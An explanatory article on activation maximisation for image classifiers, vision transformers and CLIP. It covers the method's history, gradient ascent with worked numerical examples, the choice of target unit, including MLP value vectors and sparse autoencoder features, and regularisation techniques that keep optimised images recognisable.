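# Generating Diverse Images to Show What a Neural Network Unit Responds To

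## Units, activations and the search for a preferred image

Activation maximisation, which dates from 2009, is a method for studying artificial neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one part of the network whose response is a single number, starts from an image of random noise, and gradually changes the pixels to increase that number. The resulting image is a clue to what that part of the network responds to. A single image can mislead, because the same part may respond strongly to images that look nothing alike. A family of later methods therefore computes several images for the same part and pushes them to differ.

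### Image classifiers and their parts

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and gives a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "bell pepper" or "ostrich". *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examines a classifier that takes colour pictures of 227 by 227 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each picture consists of 154,587 numbers.

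A neural network turns these numbers into scores through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and then applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. The numbers a layer produces for a given picture are its activations, and the calculation that produces each one is a neuron. Training adjusts the weights (about 60 million of them in AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012) until the right class usually gets the highest score. Activation maximisation is done after training and does not change the weights.

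A unit is any part of the network whose response to an image is one number. It can be a neuron, a class score, the average over a group of neurons, or a weighted mix of the neurons in a layer.

A convolutional network, or convnet, is one of the two designs that matter most for images. In a convnet, a layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture and records the result at every position. Each filter produces a map of activations, called a channel, laid out like the picture. The fifth convolutional layer in the network of Yosinski and colleagues has 256 channels, each a map of 13 by 13 activations. Because the layer uses the same filter at every position, a channel responds to its pattern anywhere in the picture.

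*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The model adds a code for each patch's position and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The classifier bases its prediction on that token's final state. Attention layers, which mix information across all patches, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each patch's vector separately. The smallest model in the paper has twelve such pairs, with 3,072 hidden neurons in each MLP layer. Each hidden neuron adds its own vector, called its value vector, to the layer's output. A vision transformer has to learn nearly all of a picture's two-dimensional layout from data, whereas a convnet has that layout built into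 every layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the vision transformer fell a few percentage points short of comparable convnets after training on ImageNet alone, but matched or beat them after training on much larger collections.

Most of the networks in this field were trained on photographs from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full collection has 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts. Researchers who say "ImageNet" usually mean the subset used for a yearly competition, which has 1,000 classes. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) lists 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images in this subset. Each photograph has exactly one label, and no class contains another. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 breeds of dog among the classes but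 only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). The large number of dog classes probably explains why dog faces and fur turn up so often when researchers look at what inner units respond to.

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Its image encoder and text encoder map images and texts into one shared space, where matching pairs end up close together and mismatched ones far apart, so CLIP has no fixed list of classes. The image encoder can be a convnet or a vision transformer (*Generative Models*, 2026), so its units can be studied with the same methods as a classifier's.

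### The preferred stimulus, from cats to networks

Neuroscientists were looking for the images that drive a single unit long before artificial network researchers were. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto the retina. Round spots, which work well on cells in the eye, at first failed to drive the cortical cells. Haueis (2016), in *The life of the cortical column*, describes how they found an effective stimulus by luck in 1958. After hours on one cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the apparatus, and the cell fired "like a machine gun". They guessed that the cell was responding not to the dot but to a thin line of shadow that the edge of the moving slide cast on the retina at a particular angle.

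Hubel and Wiesel published systematic results a year later in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959). They recorded several hundred cells in 24 cats and studied 45 of them closely, for two to nine hours each. One cell responded weakly to a small spot in the middle of its receptive field (the area of the retina from which light can influence the cell) and not at all to a large spot that covered the whole field. It responded strongly to an upright slit of light, one degree wide and eight degrees long, but not to the same slit laid on its side. They mapped the field and found that light on a narrow upright strip excited the cell, while light on either side of the strip inhibited it. The upright slit therefore filled the excitatory strip without reaching the inhibitory areas.

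Some cells hardly reacted to small spots, and there was no map to go by. For those, Hubel and Wiesel kept changing the size, shape and orientation of the light until a clear response appeared. That is a search for the cell's preferred stimulus, the input that makes it respond most strongly, carried out by hand. ("Preferred" is only the traditional word for a strong response.)

The 1958 cell was what Hubel and Wiesel later named a complex cell. According to Haueis, such cells need a line at the right angle but not at one particular position. A picture of one bar in one place is therefore a correct but incomplete account of what drives the cell, because the same bar a little to the left would drive it just as well. A change to the image that leaves a unit's response nearly the same is called an invariance of that unit.

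### Activation maximisation step by step

An artificial network makes the search far easier, since a researcher can read off every activation exactly and can also calculate how each pixel affects it. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, used this to state the search as an optimisation problem. Write x for an image and a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on that image. The goal is

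x* = argmax a(x)

that is, the image x* for which a(x) is as large as possible. Nobody can try every image, so the computer starts somewhere, usually at random noise, and repeats a small step uphill:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

The gradient ∂a/∂x has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the activation changes as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation calculates this gradient, just as it calculates the gradients used to update the weights during training, but here the weights stay fixed and the update is applied to the picture. The step size η is a small positive number. The run ends when the activation is barely rising or after a set number of steps.

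Take the smallest possible case, a picture of two pixels and a unit that only computes a weighted sum:

a(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂

Positive brightness values are lighter than average grey, and negative ones are darker. The gradient is (3, −4) at every point. If we start from x = (0.2, 0.1), where the activation is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and set η = 0.1, the first step adds 0.1 × (3, −4) = (0.3, −0.4). This gives x = (0.5, −0.3) and an activation of 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7. The second step adds the same amount, which gives x = (0.8, −0.7) and an activation of 2.4 + 2.8 = 5.2. The first pixel gets lighter and the second darker, matching the signs of their weights.

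The activation can grow without limit because a weighted sum has no largest value. Each step adds another 2.5, and after a hundred steps the activation is 250.2 and the pixel values are 30.2 and −39.9, which no screen could display. The problem therefore has no solution unless the pixel values are limited. Erhan and colleagues fixed the length of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) and scaled the image back to that length after each step. The table compares the two procedures, with the length fixed at 1.

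| | Pixels, no limit | Activation | Pixels, rescaled after each step | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.2 | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.2 |
| After step 1 | (0.50, −0.30) | 2.7 | (0.86, −0.51) | 4.63 |
| After step 2 | (0.80, −0.70) | 5.2 | (0.78, −0.62) | 4.83 |
| After step 100 | (30.2, −39.9) | 250.2 | (0.60, −0.80) | 5.00 |

With rescaling, the image settles at (0.6, −0.8), which is the unit's weights scaled down to length 1. The preferred image of any linear unit is likewise its filter, scaled to length 1.

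The best image changes with the limit placed on the pixels. If each pixel may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the best image is (1, −1), with an activation of 7, and it no longer shows that the second weight is larger in magnitude than the first. A third option is to subtract a penalty for large pixel values, λ(x₁² + x₂²), from the activation. The best image is then the weights divided by 2λ, so λ = 2.5 gives (0.6, −0.8) again. The choice of limit therefore affects the result even with two pixels. It matters much more with the pixels of a real photograph, because a deep network's units also respond strongly to patterns of noise that no photograph contains.

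In a deep network, the gradient changes from point to point, and gradient ascent can reach different local maxima depending on where it starts. Erhan and colleagues tested this with nine random starts per unit, in small networks for handwritten digits and for 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same picture. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, the runs no longer agreed. For such cases, they proposed averaging the results, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing all of them.

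Showing the images from several runs helps only if the runs produce different images, and starting each run from a new random point does not reliably achieve this. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) report in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, that different starts often converge to similar images. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a unit responds to only one kind of picture.

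The same survey describes the method's return to neuroscience. Two teams used it with a learned image generator to compute images for neurons in living macaques. Some of the images resembled monkeys and the human nurses the animals often met.

### Searching existing images instead

A simpler way to find images that activate a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, record the unit's activation on each, and keep the photographs with the highest activations. These are called dataset examples, and researchers commonly show the top nine.

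Dataset examples are real pictures, so they show the kind of input the network could encounter. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point out in *Feature Visualization* that searching a dataset can also return images from a unit's whole range of activations, while optimisation generally yields one extreme case.

Nguyen and colleagues list several drawbacks to searching existing photographs for a unit's preferred image. The search needs a large collection, which may still not contain the most informative image. A photograph also contains many things at once, so if a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit strongly, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Olah and colleagues see the main advantage of optimisation as its ability to separate what causes the response from what often accompanies the cause. Finally, someone still has to work out what the chosen photographs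 have in common, a difficulty that Erhan and colleagues raised in 2009.

The top nine images can also be too similar. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose nine strongest training images contain dog faces and no flowers. On live video, the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. The optimised images for the channel showed traces of flowers, so in this case they were a better indication of that response than the training images, though a weak one.

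### What a preferred image represents

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought activation maximisation to a convnet with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their unit was a class score S_c, and they searched for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where the second term is the penalty on large pixel values from the two-pixel example. They used the raw score and avoided the probability that the network derives from it by comparing all the scores, because that probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

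They called the result "representative of the class in terms of the ConvNet class scoring model", which mainly means that this network, with these weights, scores the image very highly as, say, an ostrich. The image may not look like a typical ostrich, because training only required the scores to sort photographs into the right classes. It may also score highly for other classes. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for the antelope class "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well. Still, each class has a name, so anyone can compare the image with the thing named.

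Inner units have no class labels. Yosinski and colleagues used live webcam video and photographs to find a channel that responds to faces, even though ImageNet has no face class. The channel presumably responds to faces because they are useful partial evidence for other classes. The nine training images that activated it most were all human faces, but it also responded to a cat and to lions. An image can be "representative" of such a unit because it produces the strongest response anyone could find, or because it is typical of the natural images to which the unit responds. The image that produces the strongest response can easily be atypical. If the natural images fall into visibly different kinds, which researchers call the unit's facets, no single image can be typical of them all.

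Simonyan and colleagues remarked that their images captured different aspects of a class's appearance within one picture, which a viewer then has to separate. An undated Stanford page, *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, places a second display beside a unit's best image to show which changes the unit tolerates. Methods that compute a set of images show each kind of picture in an image of its own. They take more computation and leave the viewer with more to interpret. Whether they are worth it depends on what a set of different images can show about a unit that one image cannot, and on whether the people who look at the set learn it.

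## What is being activated: neurons, class scores, directions and value vectors

Activation maximisation raises one number, and the 256-channel layer described above alone has 43,264 activations to choose from. The choice determines what the finished image is evidence of. In the table, A_z(i, j) is the activation of channel z at row i and column j, S_c is the score of class c, and h is the vector of activations at one position of a convnet layer or in one patch of a vision transformer.

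| Target | Number to maximise |
|---|---|
| Neuron at one position | A_z(i, j) |
| Channel | average of A_z(i, j) over all positions |
| Class score (logit) | S_c |
| Class probability | P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k) |
| Direction d in a layer | h · d, averaged over positions or patches |
| Sparse autoencoder feature j | z_j, a number that a second network computes from h |

A neuron at one position responds only to the pixels in its receptive field, so gradient ascent changes only those pixels. Maximising a channel's average activation tends to repeat the pattern across the whole picture. According to *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), most earlier work targeted neurons in the output layer, where each neuron corresponds to a named class. *Feature Visualization* is a prominent exception, since most of its images come from maximising channels.

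### Class scores and class probabilities

A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The scores before this step are the logits. The gradient of the log-probability shows how maximising a probability can merely suppress the other classes:

∂ log P_c/∂x = ∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂x

The term ∂S_c/∂x changes the image to raise the score for class c, and the sum changes it to lower the scores of the classes that currently have high probabilities.

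If all 1,000 ImageNet classes have the same score, "ostrich" has a probability of 0.001. Raising the ostrich score by 10 brings the probability to about 0.96. Lowering the other 999 scores by 10 instead has the same effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An image can therefore reach a probability of 0.96 without containing more evidence of an ostrich than it did at the start.

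When Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability, the results were "not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation of their reason for using logits. *Feature Visualization* also reports better-looking images from logits, but mentions another possible explanation, that softmax may be harder to optimise through. It reports that a reformulation meant to ease that difficulty gave no improvement over raw probabilities, which is weak evidence against this explanation. It adds that probabilities work well when a strong learned model of natural images constrains the result. One advantage of maximising the probability is that it penalises images that also score highly for a similar class, as the hartebeest image mentioned earlier does.

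### Directions and sparse autoencoder features

A layer's activations form a vector h in a space with one axis per neuron (or per channel, in a convnet). A direction d in this space is a weighted mix of neurons, and its response to an image is the dot product h · d. A single neuron is the special case where d has a 1 in that neuron's entry and zeros elsewhere. The dot product also grows with the length of h, so a high response does not guarantee that h points mainly along d.

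There are infinitely many directions, and it is not obvious which are worth visualising. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether random directions are as meaningful as neurons. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, though less often than single neurons do. Adding neurons together can also combine what they respond to. For example, optimising an image for the sum of a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic.

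A sparse autoencoder is a way of finding directions automatically. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, whose weights stay fixed. In the notation of Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, slightly adapted, it computes

z = ReLU(h W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = z W_dec + b_dec

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ resemble h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry z_j is a feature. The corresponding column of W_enc determines when the feature is active, and the corresponding row of W_dec, its decoder direction, is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. The hope is that features will be polysemantic (responsive to unrelated things) less often than neurons are.

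*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this to vision transformers by training on the vectors of randomly sampled patches. Maximising z_j over images then visualises a feature. *ADAPT* (2026) uses the same objective to search for texts that activate features of a language model.

More often, researchers look at the patches of existing photographs where a feature is most active. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) shows why this can mislead. Attention mixes information from the whole image, so the active patch may not contain what caused the activation. One "roaring face" feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose. Activation maximisation avoids this mistake because the gradient covers every pixel, not just those in the active patch.

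### Where value vectors come from

The MLP layers of a transformer have nearly the same form as a sparse autoencoder. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, write such a layer, without its bias terms, as

MLP(h) = GELU(h W_in) W_out

Here h is the row vector for one patch (or for the class token). GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU whose output can be slightly negative, down to about −0.17. In the smallest vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, h has 768 entries, W_in is 768 × 3,072, and W_out is 3,072 × 768.

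Call column i of W_in the key k_i and row i of W_out the value vector v_i. Multiplying h by W_in takes the dot product of h with every key. GELU turns each dot product into a coefficient

m_i = GELU(h · k_i)

which is the activation of hidden neuron i. Multiplying the row of coefficients by W_out then adds up the value vectors, each scaled by its coefficient:

MLP(h) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … + m_3072 v_3072

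The network adds this sum to h and passes the result on. With twelve MLP layers, the model has 36,864 value vectors.

For example, suppose h = (1, 1) and there are two hidden neurons, with keys k_1 = (−1, 3) and k_2 = (0, −1) and value vectors v_1 = (1, 0.5) and v_2 = (0, 1). The dot products of h with the keys are 2 and −1, and GELU turns them into 1.95 and −0.16. The output is 1.95 × (1, 0.5) − 0.16 × (0, 1) = (1.95, 0.82), and almost all of it comes from the first neuron.

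The names "key" and "value" come from work on language models. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) comp
ares each key-value pair to an entry in a memory. The key matches a pattern in the input, and the value is what the layer adds when the match is good.

### Two ways to "activate" a value vector

A value vector is a row of trained weights that is the same for every image, so an image can't activate it. A researcher who wants to generate an image for v_i has to choose a number that depends on the image, and there are two natural candidates.

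One objective is the coefficient GELU(h · k_i), which measures how strongly the layer adds v_i. The optimised image then shows what makes the layer add v_i, and it depends only on the key k_i, because v_i does not appear in the formula. The other objective is the projection h · v_i, which measures how far the hidden state h already extends along v_i. Many parts of the network can move h in that direction, including attention layers and other neurons, so the image shows what the network represents along v_i, whether or not neuron i contributed.

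Gradient ascent on the coefficient can lead to a different image than gradient ascent on the projection. In the example above, the state (1, 1) gives the first neuron a coefficient of 1.95, and the state's projection onto v_1 is 1.5. Suppose another image produces the state (4, 1). Its dot product with k_1 is −1 and the coefficient is −0.16, so the neuron is practically off, but the projection is higher, at 4.5.

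The best figures on how closely keys and values agree in real networks are for language models. Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model and found the text that most activated each key. They then checked whether the corresponding value vector gave its highest score to the word that came next in that text. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5 per cent, far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, but more than 96 per cent of pairs still disagreed. The test is strict, since a value vector can favour a sensible word other than the one that came next. Even so, an image or text that maximises a coefficient is a poor guide to what the value vector adds.

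In the same paper, graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 texts that most activated each of 160 keys, counting a pattern only if it occurred in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. If the keys of vision transformers are similar, one optimised image per coefficient will often miss some of the patterns that activate the key, which is a reason to show several.

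Attention layers also have "values", but these change with every image, unlike MLP value vectors. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each patch's vector, and mixes the values of all patches with weights that depend on how well queries match keys. Vilas and colleagues also describe attention as a key-value memory, but the memory's keys come from the matrices that produce the attention values, and its value vectors are the rows of the attention layer's output matrix. Below, "value vector" always means a row of W_out in an MLP layer.

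### Reading a value vector as a list of classes

A value vector has as many entries as the hidden state, so it can also be multiplied by the output matrix to see which words it favours. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) did this with language models and found that the words often shared a recognisable concept. Intervening on the vectors cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half, so they do affect what the model produces. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) takes the same approach to models that control robots.

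In an image classifier, the output matrix E has one row per class, and the class scores are the dot products of these rows with the final state of the class token. The class reading of a value vector is E · v. Take v = (1, 0.5) and three classes:

| Class | Row of E | E · v |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 |
| Racket | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 |
| Bear | (−0.2, 0.7) | −0.2 + 0.35 = 0.15 |

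Adding v to the class token's final state would raise the tennis ball score by 0.95 and the bear score by only 0.15. A coefficient of 2 would double all three numbers without changing their order. Vilas and colleagues scale the rows of E and W_out to length 1 before computing the scores they report. In this example, scaling moves racket to the top, with 0.998 against 0.94 for tennis ball. The racket row points in almost the same direction as v and scored lower before scaling only because it was shorter. The top class on a list can therefore depend on scaling, which makes it unreliable.

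Reading an earlier layer's value vector as class scores captures only its direct effect and ignores how later layers change what the MLP layer added. It also assumes that earlier layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which the 2020 paper on language models called naive. Vilas and colleagues found the closest matches between value vectors and classes in the deeper blocks, where the matches were much closer than in a network with random weights. One variant, which averages all patches instead of using a class token, was an exception. The researchers suggest that it may spread each class over several value vectors.

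They also print some of the lists. In layer 11 of a model with 32-pixel patches, one value vector favours racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball, and another favours five classes related to spiders. A third list is strawberry, pineapple, tray and banana. Three of these are fruit. The tray could be there because photographs of trays often include food, in which case the vector may stand for something like served food, but we can't tell from the class names alone. Another model has a value vector that favours guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster and catamaran, and it is hard to see what all five have in common.

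Vilas and colleagues chose these examples by hand from the layers with the highest scores, so the lists don't show how many value vectors are interpretable. The lists are also limited to ImageNet classes, which don't include fur, gravel or stripes, so a value vector that stands for stripes can appear only as a list of striped things. They did not establish what the keys respond to, but generating an image that maximises the coefficient is one way to find out.

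### Pictures of what a part of the network adds

Some recent methods replace the list of class names with a picture. The Diffusion Steering Lens, which Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, introduced, does this for a CLIP image encoder that comes with a diffusion model able to turn the encoder's output into images. It works in four steps:

1. Run the encoder on a photograph and on random noise, and record the output of one part, such as an attention head, in both cases. Call these outputs o and o*.
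2. Replace the part's output with o* + 100 × (o − o*), which greatly exaggerates the difference.
3. Hold all later attention heads and MLP layers at their outputs for the noise image, so that only the direct contribution gets through.
4. Have the diffusion model turn the encoder's final output into a picture.

The picture shows what the part contributed on this one photograph, and a different photograph may give a different picture. The method does not search for an input that activates the part. In one test, the researchers pasted a flower onto ImageNet photographs and switched off the heads whose pictures showed a flower. This moved the encoder's output back towards its output for the photograph without the flower, nearly as far as switching off heads chosen by measuring each one's effect. This is good evidence that the pictures reflect something real, though only for attention heads, not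 single value vectors. The researchers warn that steering may alter the content and that the diffusion model can introduce artefacts.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, come closer to a single vector. They take a photograph and change a sparse autoencoder feature along its decoder direction w_j in the patches where it is most active:

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_j w_j

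Setting γ = 0 removes the feature, and setting γ = 2 doubles it. A decoder turns the altered patch vectors back into a picture. By comparing the versions, the viewer can distinguish features that are active in the same places, such as one for the presence of a pattern and one for its density.

To test the altered pictures, Gu and colleagues gave an explanation of a feature to a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, rather than to a person, and had it predict which of two new photographs activates the feature more. On bird photographs, with features from the DINOv3 encoder, adding the altered pictures to high- and low-activation examples raised accuracy slightly, from 73.0 to 74.8 per cent. On ImageNet, accuracy fell slightly, from 76.9 to 76.2 per cent.

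### Optimised images for the neurons of vision transformers

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) provide the main evidence for the input side in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* They took the GELU output of one hidden neuron, which is the coefficient of that neuron's value vector, and maximised its sum over all patches. The resulting images were readable and progressed from textures in early layers to whole objects in late ones. For one neuron in layer 5, the image looked like gravel. The ImageNet photograph that activated this neuron most showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the neuron was active on the pebbles but not on the lizard.

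The same procedure failed on the queries, keys and values of attention layers, where fine-grained noise dominated the images. Ghiasi and colleagues attribute this to the network having only 768 numbers to represent its information there, compared with 3,072 in the middle of an MLP layer, so that each number represents several unrelated things. Another possible reason is that a single coordinate of a key has no special role, because rotating an attention head's queries and keys in the same way leaves all their dot products unchanged. In an MLP layer, each neuron does have its own role because GELU acts on it separately. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

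Some of their examples show how a single optimised image can mislead. In a CLIP model, the image for one neuron shows a crowd of people, but the photographs that most strongly activate it suggest that it responds to many copies of any object. Another neuron's image shows skulls and tombstones, but its top photographs also include zombies and bloody weapons, so the researchers take it to respond to morbidity in general.

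Ghiasi and colleagues judged the images themselves, while *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) collected more than 15,000 responses from other people on features of six vision transformers. People consistently found large general-purpose models, with or without language in their training, harder to interpret than classifiers of the same size trained on labels. Features active in a small area were easier to interpret. So the striking concept neurons in CLIP don't mean that its units are easy to interpret in general.

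No published study appears to have optimised sets of different images for value vectors and had people rate them. The closest is *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), in which four people and two AI models rated sets of four images for 100 sparse autoencoder features, including sets from a method called EnergyDPS. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had 16 participants judge whether visualisations of sparse autoencoder features and neurons were interpretable, but did not test whether several different optimised images help. The evidence for using diverse images with value vectors therefore comes from examples like the crowd and the tombstones, and from results for other kinds of unit.

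## Constraints that keep an optimised image recognisable

Limiting pixel brightness, as in the two-pixel example, stops the activation from growing forever but doesn't make the image recognisable. In a deep network, plain gradient ascent covers the image in fine noise. *Feature Visualization* reports that carefully tuning the step size does not help. After a long run, some of what the unit detects begins to show, but the noise still dominates.

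The noise is high-frequency, meaning brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next, as in a fine checkerboard. Photographs consist largely of low frequencies, patterns that change slowly across the picture, because neighbouring pixels mostly have similar values. Researchers therefore add an image prior, which is a constraint or learned model that keeps optimised images close to natural ones. The simplest priors are hand-made rules.

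### Where the noise comes from

Part of the cause is the way convnets shrink a picture as it passes through the layers. A strided convolution moves its filter two or more pixels at a time. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row of seven covers pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 count twice. If every weight in the filter is 1, the gradient of the summed outputs is (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1). Each step of gradient ascent adds this uneven pattern to the picture, however smooth the picture was. In two dimensions, the pattern is a checkerboard.

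Max-pooling has a similar effect. It keeps only the largest activation in each small block, so only that activation gets a nonzero gradient. If two neighbouring blocks contain (0.2, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.4), their gradients are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Average-pooling would give every entry a gradient of ½.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the share of high frequencies in the gradient of ResNet50, a convnet with 50 layers, and found that it jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the architecture produces much of the noise even without training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly reduced the noise. Filtering the gradient helped less with a vision transformer, and the researchers suspect a different mechanism there.

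The network really does respond strongly to the finished image, so the noise is not just a fault in the calculation. The same thing happens with adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier choose the wrong class. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* describes how to make them with activation maximisation. The search starts from a photograph of a ladybird, say, and raises the score for "monarch butterfly" over 30 steps. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, no pixel may change by more than 0.01 for a ResNet or 0.05 for a vision transformer. The classifier then labels the picture a butterfly, even though it still looks like a ladybird to a person.

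A search that starts from random noise, with no limit on how much it can change the image, can follow high-frequency patterns much further than an adversarial example can. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that these patterns are less common in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which supports a connection between the two.

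### Penalising rapid changes

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels. Total variation adds up these differences over the whole picture:

TV(x) = Σ_{i,j} ( |x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j}| )

Here x_{i,j} is the brightness at row i and column j, and the search maximises a(x) − λ TV(x). Some versions square the differences. The table gives both versions for a single row of six pixels.

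| Row | Pixels | Sum of differences | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Sharp edge | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradual change | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Both versions penalise the alternating row most. The squared version also penalises a sharp edge more than a blurred one, whereas the plain version penalises them equally. Neither version distinguishes noise from real fine detail such as fur or gravel, so a large λ removes both. A small λ may remove too little. The adversarial examples above were found even though the search included a total variation penalty on the changes.

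Blurring the image slightly after each step has much the same effect. According to *Feature Visualization*, this in effect penalises higher frequencies more, and it also wears away edges. A bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels only if their values are similar, preserves edges somewhat better. Another option is to blur the gradient instead of the image. Fine detail can then still build up, but only if the gradient keeps adding it over many steps.

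### Shifting, rotating and rescaling

A second kind of rule requires the image to keep activating the unit after small random changes. Before each step, the computer picks a transformation τ at random, applies it to the picture and calculates the gradient through the transformed version. Over many steps, this approximately maximises the average

E_τ[ a(τ(x)) ]

A unit whose weights along a row are +1, −1, +1, −1 shows why this suppresses noise. The pixel row (1, −1, 1, −1) gives an activation of 4. Shifting the pattern by one pixel changes the activation to −4, so the average over the two positions is zero. A broad shape hardly changes under such a shift, so averaging preserves most of its contribution to the activation.

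*Feature Visualization* lists the settings used for most of its images. At each of 2,560 steps, the program shifts the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves more generally that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies and that averaging over random perturbations dampens them. "Frequency" here appears to mean how rapidly the network's output changes as the pixel values change, not how rapidly brightness changes across a picture. The theorems therefore help explain why gradients are erratic and why averaging steadies them, but they don't explain the checkerboards.

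Random transformations also rule out images that activate the unit more strongly. When Fel and colleagues removed them from a search on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the class score of the resulting images rose from 3.22 to 12.4, but the images matched the statistics of real photographs less closely. Averaging over random transformations also tends to hide a unit's dependence on exact position or size.

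### Searching in the Fourier basis

The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency and a direction, a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its crests lie). The search can adjust the waves instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here the search changes z, which holds one complex number per wave. The operation ⊙ multiplies each entry of z by its fixed weight in w, and F⁻¹ turns the weighted waves back into pixels. The weights are larger for low frequencies.

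A wave with weight w changes w² times as fast as it would with weight 1, because the gradient with respect to z is w times as large and a change in z has w times the effect on the picture.

With two pixels there are only two waves. In the low-frequency wave both pixels change together, and in the high-frequency wave they change in opposite directions. The earlier example used the unit a(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂, starting from (0.2, 0.1) with η = 0.1. If the low-frequency wave has a weight of 3 and the high-frequency wave a weight of 1, the first step leads to (0.1, −0.7) instead of (0.5, −0.3). Both pixels get darker, whereas the ordinary step made the first one lighter.

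However, the best image has not changed. With the earlier penalty on large pixel values (λ = 2.5) and small enough steps, both searches end at (0.6, −0.8). If no weight is zero, every image corresponds to exactly one z and has the same activation in either description. An image that is better than all its neighbours in one description is therefore also better than them in the other.

The path matters because it can affect which of a deep network's local maxima the search reaches. Runs also stop after a set number of steps, by which point the slow high-frequency waves may not have grown much. *Feature Visualization* does not establish whether the method only speeds up the search or also helps it reach better maxima. Its images kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, which suggests that the runs had not finished. But the method also reduced noise with every other constraint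 switched off.

The benefit comes from the weights, because without them plain gradient ascent on the waves changes the picture exactly as gradient ascent on the pixels does, apart from the step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* attributes the noise suppression to the Fourier form itself, but its published algorithm has no weights, so its random transformations may explain more of the effect.

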